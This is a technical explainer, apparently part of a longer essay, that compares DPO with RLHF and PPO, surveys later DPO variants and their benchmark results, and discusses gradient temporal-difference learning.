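Z doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy. With two equally likely answers, rewards of 1 and 0, and β = 1, the formula gives the better answer a probability of 73%, as in the RLHF example at the start.

π\* is the best of all possible policies, including those that no network can represent, so the derivation's first assumption is that the network can come close to it.

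Researchers already knew this formula, but they couldn't use it directly because nobody can sum over all possible answers to find Z. Rafailov and colleagues turned it around to express the reward in terms of the policy:

r(y) = β ln(π\*(y)/ref(y)) + β ln Z

They then used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of preferences from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

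σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The second assumption is that the difference between two answers' rewards determines how likely people are to prefer one to the other. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred, and if they differ by 1, the higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance. This requires each answer to have a single score, so people can't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) calls this unreasonable for data that combine many raters. But reward models in RLHF usually rely on the same assumption, so it doesn't distinguish DPO from RLHF.

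Because A and B answer the same question, β ln Z is the same for both and cancels when we subtract their rewards. Replacing π\* with the policy being trained gives the DPO loss for a pair in which A is the preferred answer:

loss = −ln σ(β ln(π(A)/ref(A)) − β ln(π(B)/ref(B)))

Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference policy gives answers A and B a probability of 0.01 each. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.693. If training raises A to 0.02 and lowers B to 0.005, the ratios become 2 and 0.5. Their logarithms differ by ln 4, or 1.39. Multiplying by β gives 0.139, so the loss falls to −ln σ(0.139), or 0.626.

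Each gradient step pushes A up and B down, with a weight that shrinks as the gap between them grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could cause the model to degenerate.

The equivalence fails at the third assumption, which is that minimizing this loss on the available pairs recovers the right reward for every answer, including those nobody compared.

### Answers that nobody compared

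Z was the only term that contained the other possible answers, so canceling it removed them from the loss. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) shows the consequence in an example with three possible answers and one comparison, in which answer 1 beat answer 2.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy with the lowest possible DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
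| RLHF's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives the first two answers probabilities *a* and *b*, the DPO loss is ln(1 + (*b*/*a*)^β). This is smallest when *b* = 0, whatever *a* is, so the rest of the probability can go to answer 3, which appears nowhere in the data. RLHF can't produce that policy, because giving any probability to an answer with a reference probability of 0 makes the KL penalty infinite.

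Xu and colleagues also proved that every policy RLHF could find minimizes the DPO loss, but that other policies minimize it too. Minimizing the loss therefore doesn't guarantee a policy that RLHF could find.

The example is extreme because it treats answer 1 as certain to win, which the Bradley–Terry model allows only if the reward difference is infinite. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) avoids this assumption by letting the implied rewards of answers 1 and 2 be slightly too low. With β = 0.1, an error of 0.01 in each reward multiplies both probabilities by e^(−0.1), or 0.905. The missing 9.5% has to go to answer 3, which again makes the KL divergence infinite. Song and colleagues add that the "folklore" of equivalence assumes the learned reward is exact for every answer, which training on a sample cannot ensure.

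They call the missing requirement coverage. DPO needs global coverage, meaning that no possible policy gives any answer more than *C* times the probability the reference policy gives it. RLHF needs this only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy, provided that the reward model's scores are bounded. In both cases, the trained policy is guaranteed to fall short of the best one by at most an amount proportional to *C* times the square root of the reward error.

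A language model gives every string a nonzero probability, so a finite *C* always exists, but it can be extremely large. If each token of a 50-token answer has a reference probability of 0.001, *C* must be at least 10¹⁵⁰ for DPO. RLHF's constant is never larger than DPO's and can be much smaller, though Song and colleagues acknowledge that it can also be exponentially large. The theory explains why RLHF should be safer, but it gives neither method a useful guarantee.

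One possible remedy is to measure the KL divergence on answers the model generates during training. Song and colleagues added a penalty on this divergence to DPO and trained models to summarize Reddit posts. For the model with 2.8 billion weights, the penalty raised the share of summaries that GPT-4 judged better than the reference summaries from 44% to 51%, and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49. This supports their diagnosis, although 51% is still below published results for PPO.

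### When both answers become less likely

The loss depends only on how the two ratios compare, so it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely. In the earlier numerical example, suppose A's probability falls from 0.01 to 0.005 and B's from 0.01 to 0.00125. A's ratio is still four times B's, so the loss is still 0.626.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They trained models on a single question with one-token answers, so conflicts between examples could not be the cause. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

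Their explanation is geometric. A language model has a vector for each token and scores the token by how well its vector matches the model's internal state. To raise the score of "No" relative to "Never", training moves the state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Suppose, for simplicity, that the vectors are points on a line, with "Yes" at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 2. "No" minus "Never" is −1, so the state moves in the negative direction. This lowers the score of "No", lowers that of "Never" by twice as much, and raises that of "Yes".

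The same thing can happen in safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse dangerous requests, using pairs of its own answers. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, as similar as "No" and "Never". The model's refusal rate fell from 74% to 33%. From their theory, the researchers derived a score for how similarly the model represents two answers. When they kept only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers, the refusal rate rose. That is good evidence for their explanation, because it correctly predicted which data to remove. But the experiment compared methods that train directly on pairs, so it doesn't show how RLHF would have done with the same data.

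Whether a fall in both probabilities is harmful depends on which other answers gain probability, and DPO's loss doesn't control that. If the best answer is missing from the data, a good method has to move probability away from both answers in the pair. Song and colleagues constructed a case in which DPO does this correctly. Razin and colleagues also think displacement is often harmless in general instruction training, where DPO has worked well.

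### Does equivalence depend on the reference policy?

In May 2026, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argued that the derivation hides another assumption. The formula for π\* implies that

ln(π\*(A)/π\*(B)) = ln(ref(A)/ref(B)) + (r(A) − r(B))/β

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B by a reward difference of 0.1, β is 0.1, and the reference policy makes B ten times as likely as A. Under RLHF's best policy, the log of the ratio of A's probability to B's is the reference policy's log ratio plus the reward difference divided by β, or −2.3 + 1 = −1.3, so B is still about 3.7 times as likely as A. But DPO's loss keeps falling as A becomes more likely relative to B. Yang and colleagues conclude that the two methods optimize the same objective if and only if RLHF's best policy favors the answer people prefer in every pair.

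This result is narrow because the difference between DPO and RLHF comes from treating A as the winner every time. They acknowledge in their appendix that DPO's substitution is valid whichever answer the best policy favors. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward difference of 0.1 means that people choose A only 52.5% of the time. If the data contained both outcomes in those proportions, DPO's loss would be lowest at RLHF's optimum, where B is 3.7 times as likely as A.

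With only one label per pair, DPO's loss doesn't limit how far A's probability can rise relative to B's. But a reward model with unrestricted scores, trained on the same labels, would also push the scores of A and B apart without limit, whether or not the condition holds. The proof therefore compares DPO trained on one-sided labels with RLHF given the true reward, so it shows less about any mistake in the derivation than about the damage sparse labels can do.

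Yang and colleagues found that, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and β = 0.1, their condition failed for 45.5% of the pairs in a common preference dataset. Long answers have lower probabilities than short ones because they contain more tokens, so the condition can easily fail when people prefer the longer answer. The failure rate therefore doesn't mean that the reference policy was badly misaligned in nearly half the cases.

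The measurement is still a useful warning that a model can reduce DPO's loss while still giving the rejected answer a higher probability, because the loss measures progress relative to the reference policy. Yang and colleagues deliberately made the problem worse by first training the reference policy on 20% to 40% of the rejected answers. DPO then had length-adjusted win rates of 15% to 17% on AlpacaEval 2, a newer version of the chat benchmark, compared with 24% to 28% for a variant of the loss that requires a larger gap between the answers.

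### DPO against PPO

If the two methods were equivalent in practice, neither should win consistently. The first results favored DPO. Using GPT-4 to evaluate summaries of Reddit posts, Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO's summaries beat human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons.

Later comparisons mostly favored PPO. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with both methods on each of five preference datasets and tested the resulting models on eleven benchmarks. Xu and colleagues compared the methods on dialogue, safety and programming. The table shows both studies' main results, with Ivison and colleagues' scores averaged over the five datasets.

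| Test | Model | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven benchmarks (Ivison and colleagues) | Tülu 2 13B | 57.7 | 58.4 |
| Dialogue, share of direct comparisons won | Llama 2 7B | 30% | 42% |
| Share of answers judged safe | Llama 2 7B | 95.8% | 99.5% |
| Introductory programming problems solved | Code Llama 34B | 34.2%\* | 44.4% |
| Competition programming problems solved | Code Llama 34B | 0% | 22.4% |

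\* Several rounds of DPO on the model's own programs.

On the programming tests, DPO made the model worse than it was before preference training, when it solved 38.6% of the introductory problems and 15.2% of the competition problems. But these tests don't isolate the effect of the loss, because PPO's reward came from running the programs the model wrote during training, while DPO learned the competition problems from a fixed set of right and wrong solutions. Repeating DPO on the model's own programs raised its competition score only to 3.2%, so fresh data alone didn't make DPO match PPO.

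PPO's results also depended heavily on details outside the update rule, as in Engstrom and colleagues' robot simulations. Xu and colleagues improved PPO by standardizing the advantages, using much larger batches and slowly updating the reference policy. Without these changes, it solved only 18% of the introductory problems, less than half as many as the untrained model. Such details may also explain some of DPO's early success, since the PPO models available in 2023 were often poor. Rafailov and colleagues couldn't get a public PPO dialogue model to beat Pythia-2.8B, a small model without preference training.

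DPO and RLHF are equivalent in theory only if they use the same fixed reference policy. Xu and colleagues' best version of PPO updates its reference policy, so it no longer solves the problem from which DPO was derived. On dialogue, however, PPO scored higher than DPO even without the three changes.

DPO's performance depended heavily on how well its data matched the model. In Xu and colleagues' safety tests, DPO produced safe answers 55% of the time when the reference policy had been trained only on general instructions. Training that policy on safe answers from the preference dataset raised the figure to 72%. Removing pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe raised it to 96%. Four rounds of DPO on newly generated answers labeled by a reward model reached 99.9%, although PPO's answers remained more helpful. The coverage theory predicts this pattern, since each change brings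 the comparisons closer to what the model generates or makes them more informative.

Ivison and colleagues' comparison is the fairest test of ordinary use, because both methods started from the same model and the same preference data. PPO scored higher on all five datasets, but by only 0.7 points on average. It was 2.9 points better on coding and 2.5 points worse on truthfulness. The choice of data mattered far more. Across 14 datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, and on six of them it was below or barely above the model's score of 56.8 before preference training. Someone with a limited budget would usually gain more from better data than from switching to PPO.

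### Why a separate reward model can help

Coverage explains how DPO can go wrong, but it is still puzzling that RLHF could do better. Its reward model learns from the same comparisons as DPO, and the answers generated afterward contain no new human judgments. According to information theory, passing data through a reward model can lose information but can't add any.

Swamy and colleagues proved that training directly on preferences, as DPO does, produces the same policy as reinforcement learning with a learned reward model under certain conditions. The reward model and the policy must be able to represent the same set of rewards, and training must find the exact optimum. With a reference policy, the network must also be able to represent the best policy.

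They then compared offline and online training, using DPO's loss, the same starting model, the same human comparisons and the same settings for both. The offline version trained directly on the comparisons. The online version first used them to train a reward model, then generated 25 answers to each question and trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. On Reddit summaries, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, whether they used all the preference data or only a small part. PPO's update rule can't explain the gap, because neither version used PPO.

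Several other explanations fit the results poorly. Nearly tripling the number of questions for the online version barely helped, so the benefit didn't come simply from more generated examples. The reward model still improved the policy when all the comparisons came from one narrow source, so the improvement didn't depend on more varied data. Stronger KL regularization couldn't fully explain the benefit either, because both versions used the same regularizer.

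Rafailov and colleagues had proved that DPO's form of the reward, a log ratio of policies, can represent every reward that matters. In the most informative experiment, Swamy and colleagues trained networks on the same data with the reward written in different forms, then tested them on new comparisons from the same source. An ordinary reward model, which gives the whole answer one score, was the most accurate, and the DPO form was the least accurate. The right reward is therefore harder to learn in the DPO form, even though that form can represent it.

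Swamy and colleagues attribute this to a gap between generation and verification, meaning that judging an answer is often simpler than producing one. In their example of a maze, a few successful routes are enough to learn that a good route reaches the exit without passing through a wall, but learning the policy directly requires evidence about which way to turn at every point. In this account, the reward model first finds a simple rule that fits the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then searches only for policies that do well by that rule. DPO has to search among all policies, including many that don't do well by any simple rule.

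If this explanation is right, the benefit of online training should vanish when judging is as hard as generating. In one test, the model had to write two-word summaries, and online training improved the win rate by about 1 point at most. In another, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a particular human summary, and online training didn't help at all. To judge by ROUGE-L, a model has to know the human summary, and then it could simply write it.

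The first test doesn't rule out Song and colleagues' theory, which would also predict a smaller gap, because there are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full ones and the preference data cover them better. The second test is harder to explain another way, because another pass of ordinary DPO still raised the ROUGE-L score slightly, so the model hadn't reached its limit. All these experiments used one family of small models and one kind of task. They are good evidence that the reward model's simplicity matters, but coverage probably matters too.

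### What DPO saves and who uses it

PPO for RLHF uses four networks: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value network. It also generates answers throughout training, which is slow. DPO needs only the first two networks, and developers can compute the reference policy's probabilities once, before training. Ivison and colleagues, whose results favored PPO, still describe DPO as more efficient in computation, speed and engineering effort. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also credits DPO with more stable training.

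These savings made preference training possible for many groups that couldn't run PPO well. Razin and colleagues list Zephyr, Tülu 2 and Llama 3 among the successful uses of direct preference training. The derivation deserves much of the credit because it produced a loss that nobody had found by trial and error. That loss remains useful when the strict equivalence doesn't hold, and even Swamy and colleagues' online method uses it.

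According to Swamy and colleagues, DPO was ubiquitous by 2025, but the developers of the most capable models almost always trained a reward model and then used online reinforcement learning. Swamy and colleagues count Llama 3 among those models, while Razin and colleagues cite it as a success for direct preference training. Both descriptions can be true because developers can use a reward model to select the preference pairs for DPO.

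The best-documented recipes for reasoning models rely on reinforcement learning rather than DPO. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 learned from answers they generated during training, as did the later DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The same pipelines could still use DPO at another stage. But when a program can check the answers, developers don't need a reward model, and GRPO also removes the need for a value network, so DPO would simplify training less.

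## Have the later variants of DPO improved on it?

Researchers have published dozens of variants of DPO, some derived from theory, others assembled from parts that had worked elsewhere, and a few found by automated search. When researchers tuned eight of them with similar effort, the best did about as well as DPO and the rest did worse. Theoretical motivation did little to predict which variants would do well.

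### Variants derived from theory

For a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, the DPO loss depends on a single number, which measures how far training has favored A:

h = ln(π(A)/ref(A)) − ln(π(B)/ref(B))

DPO loss = −ln σ(βh)

IPO (identity preference optimization), which Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, deals with preferences that are nearly certain. With β = 0.1, DPO's loss is lowest at h = 11 if 75% of people prefer A. If the preference is unanimous, as it always appears to be when a pair has only one label, the loss keeps falling as h and the implied reward gap grow without limit, so the KL penalty no longer restrains the policy. IPO instead maximizes the probability that people prefer the policy's answer, which can't exceed 100%. Its loss is

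IPO loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

With the same β, this is lowest at h = 2.5 for a 75% preference and at h = 5 for a unanimous one.

KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization), which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed in 2024, borrows from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. In that theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further gain or loss matters less than the one before. KTO trains on single answers labeled good or bad, so developers can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings without collecting pairs. Let r be ln(π(y)/ref(y)) for an answer y, and let z, the reference point, be an estimate of the policy's current KL divergence from the reference policy. Leaving out optional weights,

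loss for a good answer = 1 − σ(β(r − z))

loss for a bad answer = 1 − σ(β(z − r))

KTO's link to prospect theory is loose. Kahneman and Tversky used a different curve, and KTO omits loss aversion, the best-known part of the theory, when it gives good and bad answers equal weight.

χPO, which Audrey Huang and colleagues proposed in 2024, addresses DPO's need for data that cover every possible policy. It replaces each ln(π/ref) in DPO's loss with

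π/ref + ln(π/ref)

and caps the difference between the two answers. The extra term comes from adding a chi-squared divergence to the KL penalty, which penalizes large ratios much more heavily. Suppose an answer nobody compared has an implied reward of 1 by mistake, and β is 0.1. Ignoring the constant that makes probabilities add up to 1, DPO's formula makes that answer 22,000 times as likely as under the reference policy, while χPO's makes it about 8 times as likely. Huang and colleagues proved that χPO needs only partial coverage: if the data cover one good policy well, the trained policy will be nearly as good as that one.

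### Variants that drop the reference policy

Yu Meng, Mengzhou Xia and Danqi Chen removed the reference policy in *SimPO* (2024), which saves memory. Writing |A| for the number of tokens in A, the loss is

SimPO loss = −ln σ(β ln π(A)/|A| − β ln π(B)/|B| − γ)

Each answer's score is its average log-probability per token, and γ is the margin by which A's score should exceed B's. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) explains that using this average as the score makes the ranking of answers in training agree with their likelihood when the model generates text, which often isn't true of DPO.

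Meng and colleagues tested these parts by removing them. Removing the division by length hurt results the most, and the learned reward then rose strongly with an answer's length. Setting the margin to zero also hurt results. *RainbowPO* (2024) points out that most of the parts already existed, since an earlier method called CPO had no reference policy and ORPO divided by length.

ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), by Jiwoo Hong, Noah Lee and James Thorne (2024), also skips supervised fine-tuning, the separate stage in which a model first learns to imitate good answers. If p is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, the loss is

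ORPO loss = −ln p(A) − λ ln σ(ln[p(A)/(1 − p(A))] − ln[p(B)/(1 − p(B))])

The first term trains the model to imitate A, and the second raises the odds of A relative to those of B.

### One pair under three losses

Suppose A has 100 tokens, B has 50, and the average log-probability per token starts at −1 for both. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes A's probability up as A becomes more likely and B less likely. Each value is a percentage of the initial push, and a negative value means a push downward. DPO and IPO use β = 0.1, and SimPO uses β = 2 and γ = 1.

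| ln π(A) | ln π(B) | h | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | −50 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| −98 | −53 | 5 | 76% | 0% | 96% |
| −95 | −65 | 20 | 24% | −300% | 79% |
| −90 | −100 | 60 | 0.5% | −1,100% | 32% |

DPO's push weakens as h grows but never stops, while IPO's push stops at h = 5 and then reverses. IPO's derivation was meant to provide this limit. SimPO's push fades slowly because it depends on the log-probability per token, which changes little even when a long answer's total changes a lot. Because SimPO divides by length, it also pushes each token of the shorter answer, B, down twice as hard as it pushes each token of A up. DPO and IPO push the tokens of both answers equally hard.

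### The comparison with the most tuning

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) compared eight losses in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They gave ORPO a separate fine-tuning stage and a β, so it had the same tuning options as the others. They trained their chat models on about 208,000 conversations and then 61,000 preference pairs, and their mathematics models on 53,000 pairs. For most losses they tried at least six values of β with three or four learning rates, and the whole project took 651 GPU-days.

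The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for chat and average accuracy on six benchmarks for mathematics, both in percent. The last row covers four pointwise losses, which score each answer separately instead of comparing the two.

| Loss | Chat, Llama 3B | Chat, Llama 8B | Math, Qwen 7B | Math, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 5.0 | 10.3 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
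| DPO | 11.4 | 26.8 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | 11.2 | 28.2 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | 10.6 | 27.7 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | 10.7 | 28.3 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| Four pointwise losses | 10.3–10.6 | 20.8–23.2 | 28.4–29.4 | 30.8–31.0 |

On the 8B chat model, the four pairwise losses are within 1.5 points of each other. Each score has a reported error of about 0.8 points, which apparently covers only the evaluation; retraining with a new seed would add more. Each score is also the loss's best on that benchmark across all its settings, so lucky runs are more likely to be selected. When Gorbatovski and colleagues averaged each loss's three best settings, ORPO fell from 28.3 to 25.7, below DPO's 26.2. On mathematics, DPO's lead of about 1.3 points over SimPO is larger than the variation between seeds, so SimPO may be slightly worse there.

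Tuning mattered a great deal. DPO's best β was 0.003 on the 8B chat model but 0.1 on the 7B mathematics model, so a comparison that fixed β at the usual 0.1 would have understated DPO's performance on chat. The tuning budgets weren't perfectly equal, since SimPO was tried with only one learning rate on the 8B model.

ORPO's main practical attraction is that it needs only one training stage, but it performed better with two. In a separate experiment on the 8B model, single-stage ORPO had a win rate of 14.8%. Fine-tuning first and then applying only ORPO's second term raised it to 24.1%, close to DPO's 23.4%.

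### Comparisons at standard settings

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* tested nine losses on four models, following the set-up from the SimPO paper. It averaged scores over six tests of instruction following, knowledge and reasoning, and reported no repeated runs.

| Loss | Mistral 7B base | Llama 3 8B base | Mistral 7B instruct | Llama 3 8B instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4 | 31.9 | 34.9 | 38.6 |
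| DPO | 26.8 | 33.9 | 34.2 | 38.2 |
| IPO | 26.5 | 34.4 | 34.0 | 38.2 |
| KTO | 28.6 | 34.8 | 34.0 | 37.3 |
| SimPO | 26.4 | 34.7 | 33.7 | 37.8 |
| ORPO | 31.6 | 34.5 | 32.6 | 37.3 |

ORPO's large lead over DPO on the first model depends heavily on one instruction-following test, which accounts for about 60% of it. ORPO was also last or joint last in this table on both instruct models, which had already been through instruction training. Of the survey's 18 results on those two models, only one beat the starting model, by 0.1 points. These tests don't measure how much people like the answers, so the small losses don't mean that preference training failed, but the tests also give little basis for ranking the variants.

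Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights using DPO and 19 variants, with five seeds for each, and tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. No variant was significantly better than DPO, which averaged 49.8%. ORPO averaged 53.9%, but this 4.1-point lead was not significant under the strict threshold Li set to allow for 19 comparisons. The experiment is weak evidence that the variants make no difference, because it couldn't confirm even a four-point gain. Li also found a software bug that had kept the order of the training data the same for every seed. For 12 of the 20 methods, the final training loss was identical in all five runs, so it is unclear what the reported variation between seeds measures.

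SimPO was the only variant that differed significantly from DPO, and it scored 11.5 points lower. The settings are a likely cause, because Li used default values instead of tuning each variant. For SimPO, these were β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5. To reach SimPO's margin, the average log-probability of the preferred response's tokens must exceed that of the rejected response's by γ/β. That ratio is 5 here, so the preferred response's tokens would typically have to be about 150 times as likely as the rejected one's. The SimPO paper recommends a ratio of 0.5, which requires them to be only about 1.6 times as likely.

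With the same settings, SimPO came first on a 7B model, at 85.8% compared with 83.9% for DPO and 76.4% for supervised fine-tuning. Much of this reversal came from formatting, because SimPO's lead over supervised fine-tuning fell from 9.4 points to about 0.6 when the scorer accepted looser formatting.

### Did the derivations predict the ranking?

IPO's fix is mathematically sound, but tuned IPO and tuned DPO performed about equally well. IPO's best β for chat was 0.001, which sets its target at h = 500 and lets the probability of A relative to B grow by a factor of e⁵⁰⁰. That is a loose limit even for answers of several hundred tokens. The models made only one pass through the preference data, so overfitting to near-certain preferences was probably not what limited DPO's performance.

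KTO beat DPO on both base models in the survey and lost to it on both instruct models. None of these comparisons included χPO, the variant with the strongest guarantee, so they can't show whether partial coverage helps in practice.

f-DPO repeats DPO's derivation with other divergences in place of the usual KL penalty. The algebra is just as valid when the two policies in the KL divergence are swapped, but when Gorbatovski and colleagues tried that version on mathematics, it scored 26.7% on the 7B model and 28.4% on the 14B model, below every loss in their main comparison. It had fewer tuning trials than the others, but that alone can't easily explain why it scored more than four points below DPO on the 14B model. The derivation turns a chosen penalty into a loss but gives no basis for choosing the penalty.

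DPO's derivation helps explain why the pairwise losses did better. Its formula for the reward includes a term, β ln Z, that differs from question to question. This term cancels only when a loss subtracts one answer's reward from another's, which pointwise losses don't do. If a question's two answers have scores of 5 and 4, a pairwise loss depends only on the difference of 1, while a typical pointwise loss also pushes the 4 below zero.

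Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that pointwise losses therefore use some of a model's capacity to adjust the general level of scores for each question. In their simulations with tiny networks, the pairwise advantage appeared when questions differed in that level and the network was of intermediate size. It vanished when they removed the differences or made the network large enough to both adjust the level and rank the answers. KTO also scores answers one at a time, so by this argument it should have the same weakness, but they didn't test it.

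### Data, length and online sampling

The choice among pairwise losses made a difference of one or two points when all were tuned. Ivison and colleagues found that the choice of preference data made a much larger difference, and Swamy and colleagues found the same for training on newly generated answers. Lambert says in *Lecture 6* that people didn't find the data and settings that made DPO work until about the fall of 2023, several months after its release.

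Results also depend on how much the model is fine-tuned before preference training. Gorbatovski and colleagues first fine-tuned the 8B model on between 1% and 100% of the conversations. The final win rate more than doubled when they raised the share from 3% to 5%, and using 10% worked nearly as well as using all of them. Every loss did worse when it started from the raw model.

Li's results for online training are mixed. On the 1.5B model, a version of GRPO reached 58.0% on GSM8K, compared with 49.1% for DPO in the same set of runs. But plain fine-tuning on correct solutions reached 54.4% in about a sixth of the time. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the three methods were within half a point of each other.

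Length normalization is essential to SimPO but not to every loss. DPO and IPO don't use it, and once tuned they matched SimPO and ORPO on length-adjusted chat scores. One reason may be that subtracting the reference policy's log-probability already offsets much of the effect of length. Still, the survey cites work in which adding length normalization to DPO improved answers and made them less wordy.

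### Which variants developers use

In recipes published in 2025, developers favored DPO and practical modifications of it. Meta used DPO for Llama 4, and the Allen Institute for AI used a length-normalized version for OLMo 2. LG trained EXAONE Deep with SimPER, which, like SimPO, has no reference policy and normalizes by length. Hugging Face chose APO for SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights. One form of APO was among the pointwise losses that did worse than DPO on the 8B chat model, but Gorbatovski and colleagues found little difference between pointwise and pairwise losses at 3 billion weights. None of these four recipes included IPO, KTO or χPO.

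## Do guarantees, scaling predictions or automated search produce methods that last?

The theory behind DPO's successors was little help in predicting which would do well. Convergence proofs, quantitative predictions and automated search have mixed records too. Gradient temporal-difference learning has a sound convergence proof, but few people use it. Many developers use μP, a rule for scaling learning rates, although its main assumption fails early in training. Automated search has found methods that carry over to new tasks, but none has become a standard choice.

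### A guarantee: gradient temporal-difference learning

Many reinforcement learning methods estimate the value *V* of each state, which is the discounted reward the policy can expect from there. Temporal-difference (TD) learning updates these estimates after every step, without waiting for the final outcome. It computes the error

δ = reward + γ × *V*(next state) − *V*(state)

In the simplest case, *V* is a weighted sum of features, numbers that describe the state. If φ lists the state's features and α is the learning rate, the update is

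new weights = old weights + αδφ

Temporal-difference (TD) learning moves *V*(state) toward the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. *V*(next state) depends on the same weights, but the update treats it as fixed, so TD isn't true gradient descent.

Suppose there is one weight, *w*, and all rewards are 0. A state with feature 1 leads to a state with feature 2, so their estimated values are *w* and 2*w*, and the right answer is *w* = 0. With γ = 0.99, δ is 1.98*w* − *w* = 0.98*w*, so every update from the first state pushes *w* further from 0. If the second state ends the episode, an update from there changes *w* by −4α*w*, which outweighs the 0.98α*w* added by an update from the first state. TD therefore fails here only if the training data contain the first state much more often than the second, which can't happen when the data come from the policy under evaluation. Learning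 about one policy from another's data is called off-policy learning. In 1995 Leemon Baird published a counterexample, now usually given with seven states, in which off-policy TD diverges. *Learning to Play* calls the combination of off-policy data, approximate values and learning from one's own estimates the "deadly triad".

An obvious remedy is to minimize δ² by true gradient descent, as Baird proposed. This converges, but sometimes to the wrong values. *Fast Gradient-Descent Methods for Temporal-Difference Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Sutton, Maei and colleagues, 2009) gives an example in which state A leads with equal probability to B, which earns 1, or to C, which earns 0. Minimizing δ² gives B a value of ¾ and C a value of ¼, instead of the correct 1 and 0, because spreading the unavoidable error after A over two steps lowers the total squared error.

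Sutton and colleagues instead minimized the projected Bellman error, which is zero at the solution TD is looking for:

error = E[δφ]ᵀ E[φφᵀ]⁻¹ E[δφ]

Here E means an average over the data. The gradient of this error multiplies several averages together, and a single sample can't estimate such a product. They therefore added a second set of weights, *h*, which learns to predict δ from the features:

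new *h* = old *h* + β(δ − φ·*h*)φ

new weights = old weights + αδφ − αγφ′(φ·*h*)

Here φ′ lists the next state's features and β is a second learning rate. The method is called TDC, for TD with gradient correction, because it adds a term to the TD update for the effect on the next state's value. In the one-weight example, *h* settles at 0.98*w*. The update then changes *w* by α(0.98*w* − 1.98 × 0.98*w*), or −0.96α*w*, so the weight now shrinks toward the right answer.

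Sutton and colleagues proved that TDC converges for values that are linear in the features, even with off-policy data. It takes about twice as much computation as TD. On Baird's counterexample, TD diverged and TDC converged. TDC also learned about as fast as TD on four small problems and on evaluating positions in 9×9 Go, but these tests don't show that the guarantee improves results, because they used on-policy data, for which TD already converges. Slides for the paper called the work "a breakthrough in RL", while acknowledging that it covered only linear values, one-step updates and the evaluation of a fixed policy.

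### Why practice kept the unsound method

A few years later, DeepMind's DQN learned to play Atari games with a neural network and Q-learning, a form of TD that estimates the value of each action. It kept the unsound update and added two heuristics, replay and a target network. Replay stores past experience and trains the network on random samples of it. The target network is an older, occasionally refreshed copy of the value network that supplies the next state's value.

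A target network can't prevent divergence by itself. In the one-weight example, if training fits *w* fully to the frozen target, *w* nearly doubles at every refresh. Yet the heuristics worked well enough in practice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) found that deep Q-learning was much more stable when it used a separate network for the targets and corrected a tendency to overestimate values. Some instability remained, and it increased when training strongly favored some stored experiences over others.

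Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021) later proved, in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, that learning with a target network converges for linear values after two changes to the method: a different way of updating the target network and a penalty on large weights. In the one-weight example, a strong enough penalty makes *w* shrink at every refresh instead of doubling.

Gradient TD was hard to use with neural networks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces* (Elelimy, Daley and colleagues, 2025) reports that an early extension to neural networks required second-order information. Work in 2022 removed that requirement but allowed only one-step updates, which spread information about rewards slowly.

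Elelimy and colleagues extended the method to multi-step updates and used it to train PPO's value network. On four simulated robot tasks, their version clearly beat PPO on two, matched it on the others, and ran no slower. However, they tuned their version's learning rates and one other setting but left PPO at its usual defaults. A second algorithm, which learns from each step as it happens and stores none of them, beat ordinary Q-learning on all five games in a simplified Atari benchmark. The Atari result is stronger evidence for gradient TD because both methods were tuned in the same way.

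The variant closest to the exact gradient, which should converge to a local optimum, did worse than TDC. The best variant adds a penalty that keeps *h* small, but nobody has proved that either it or TDC converges with neural networks.

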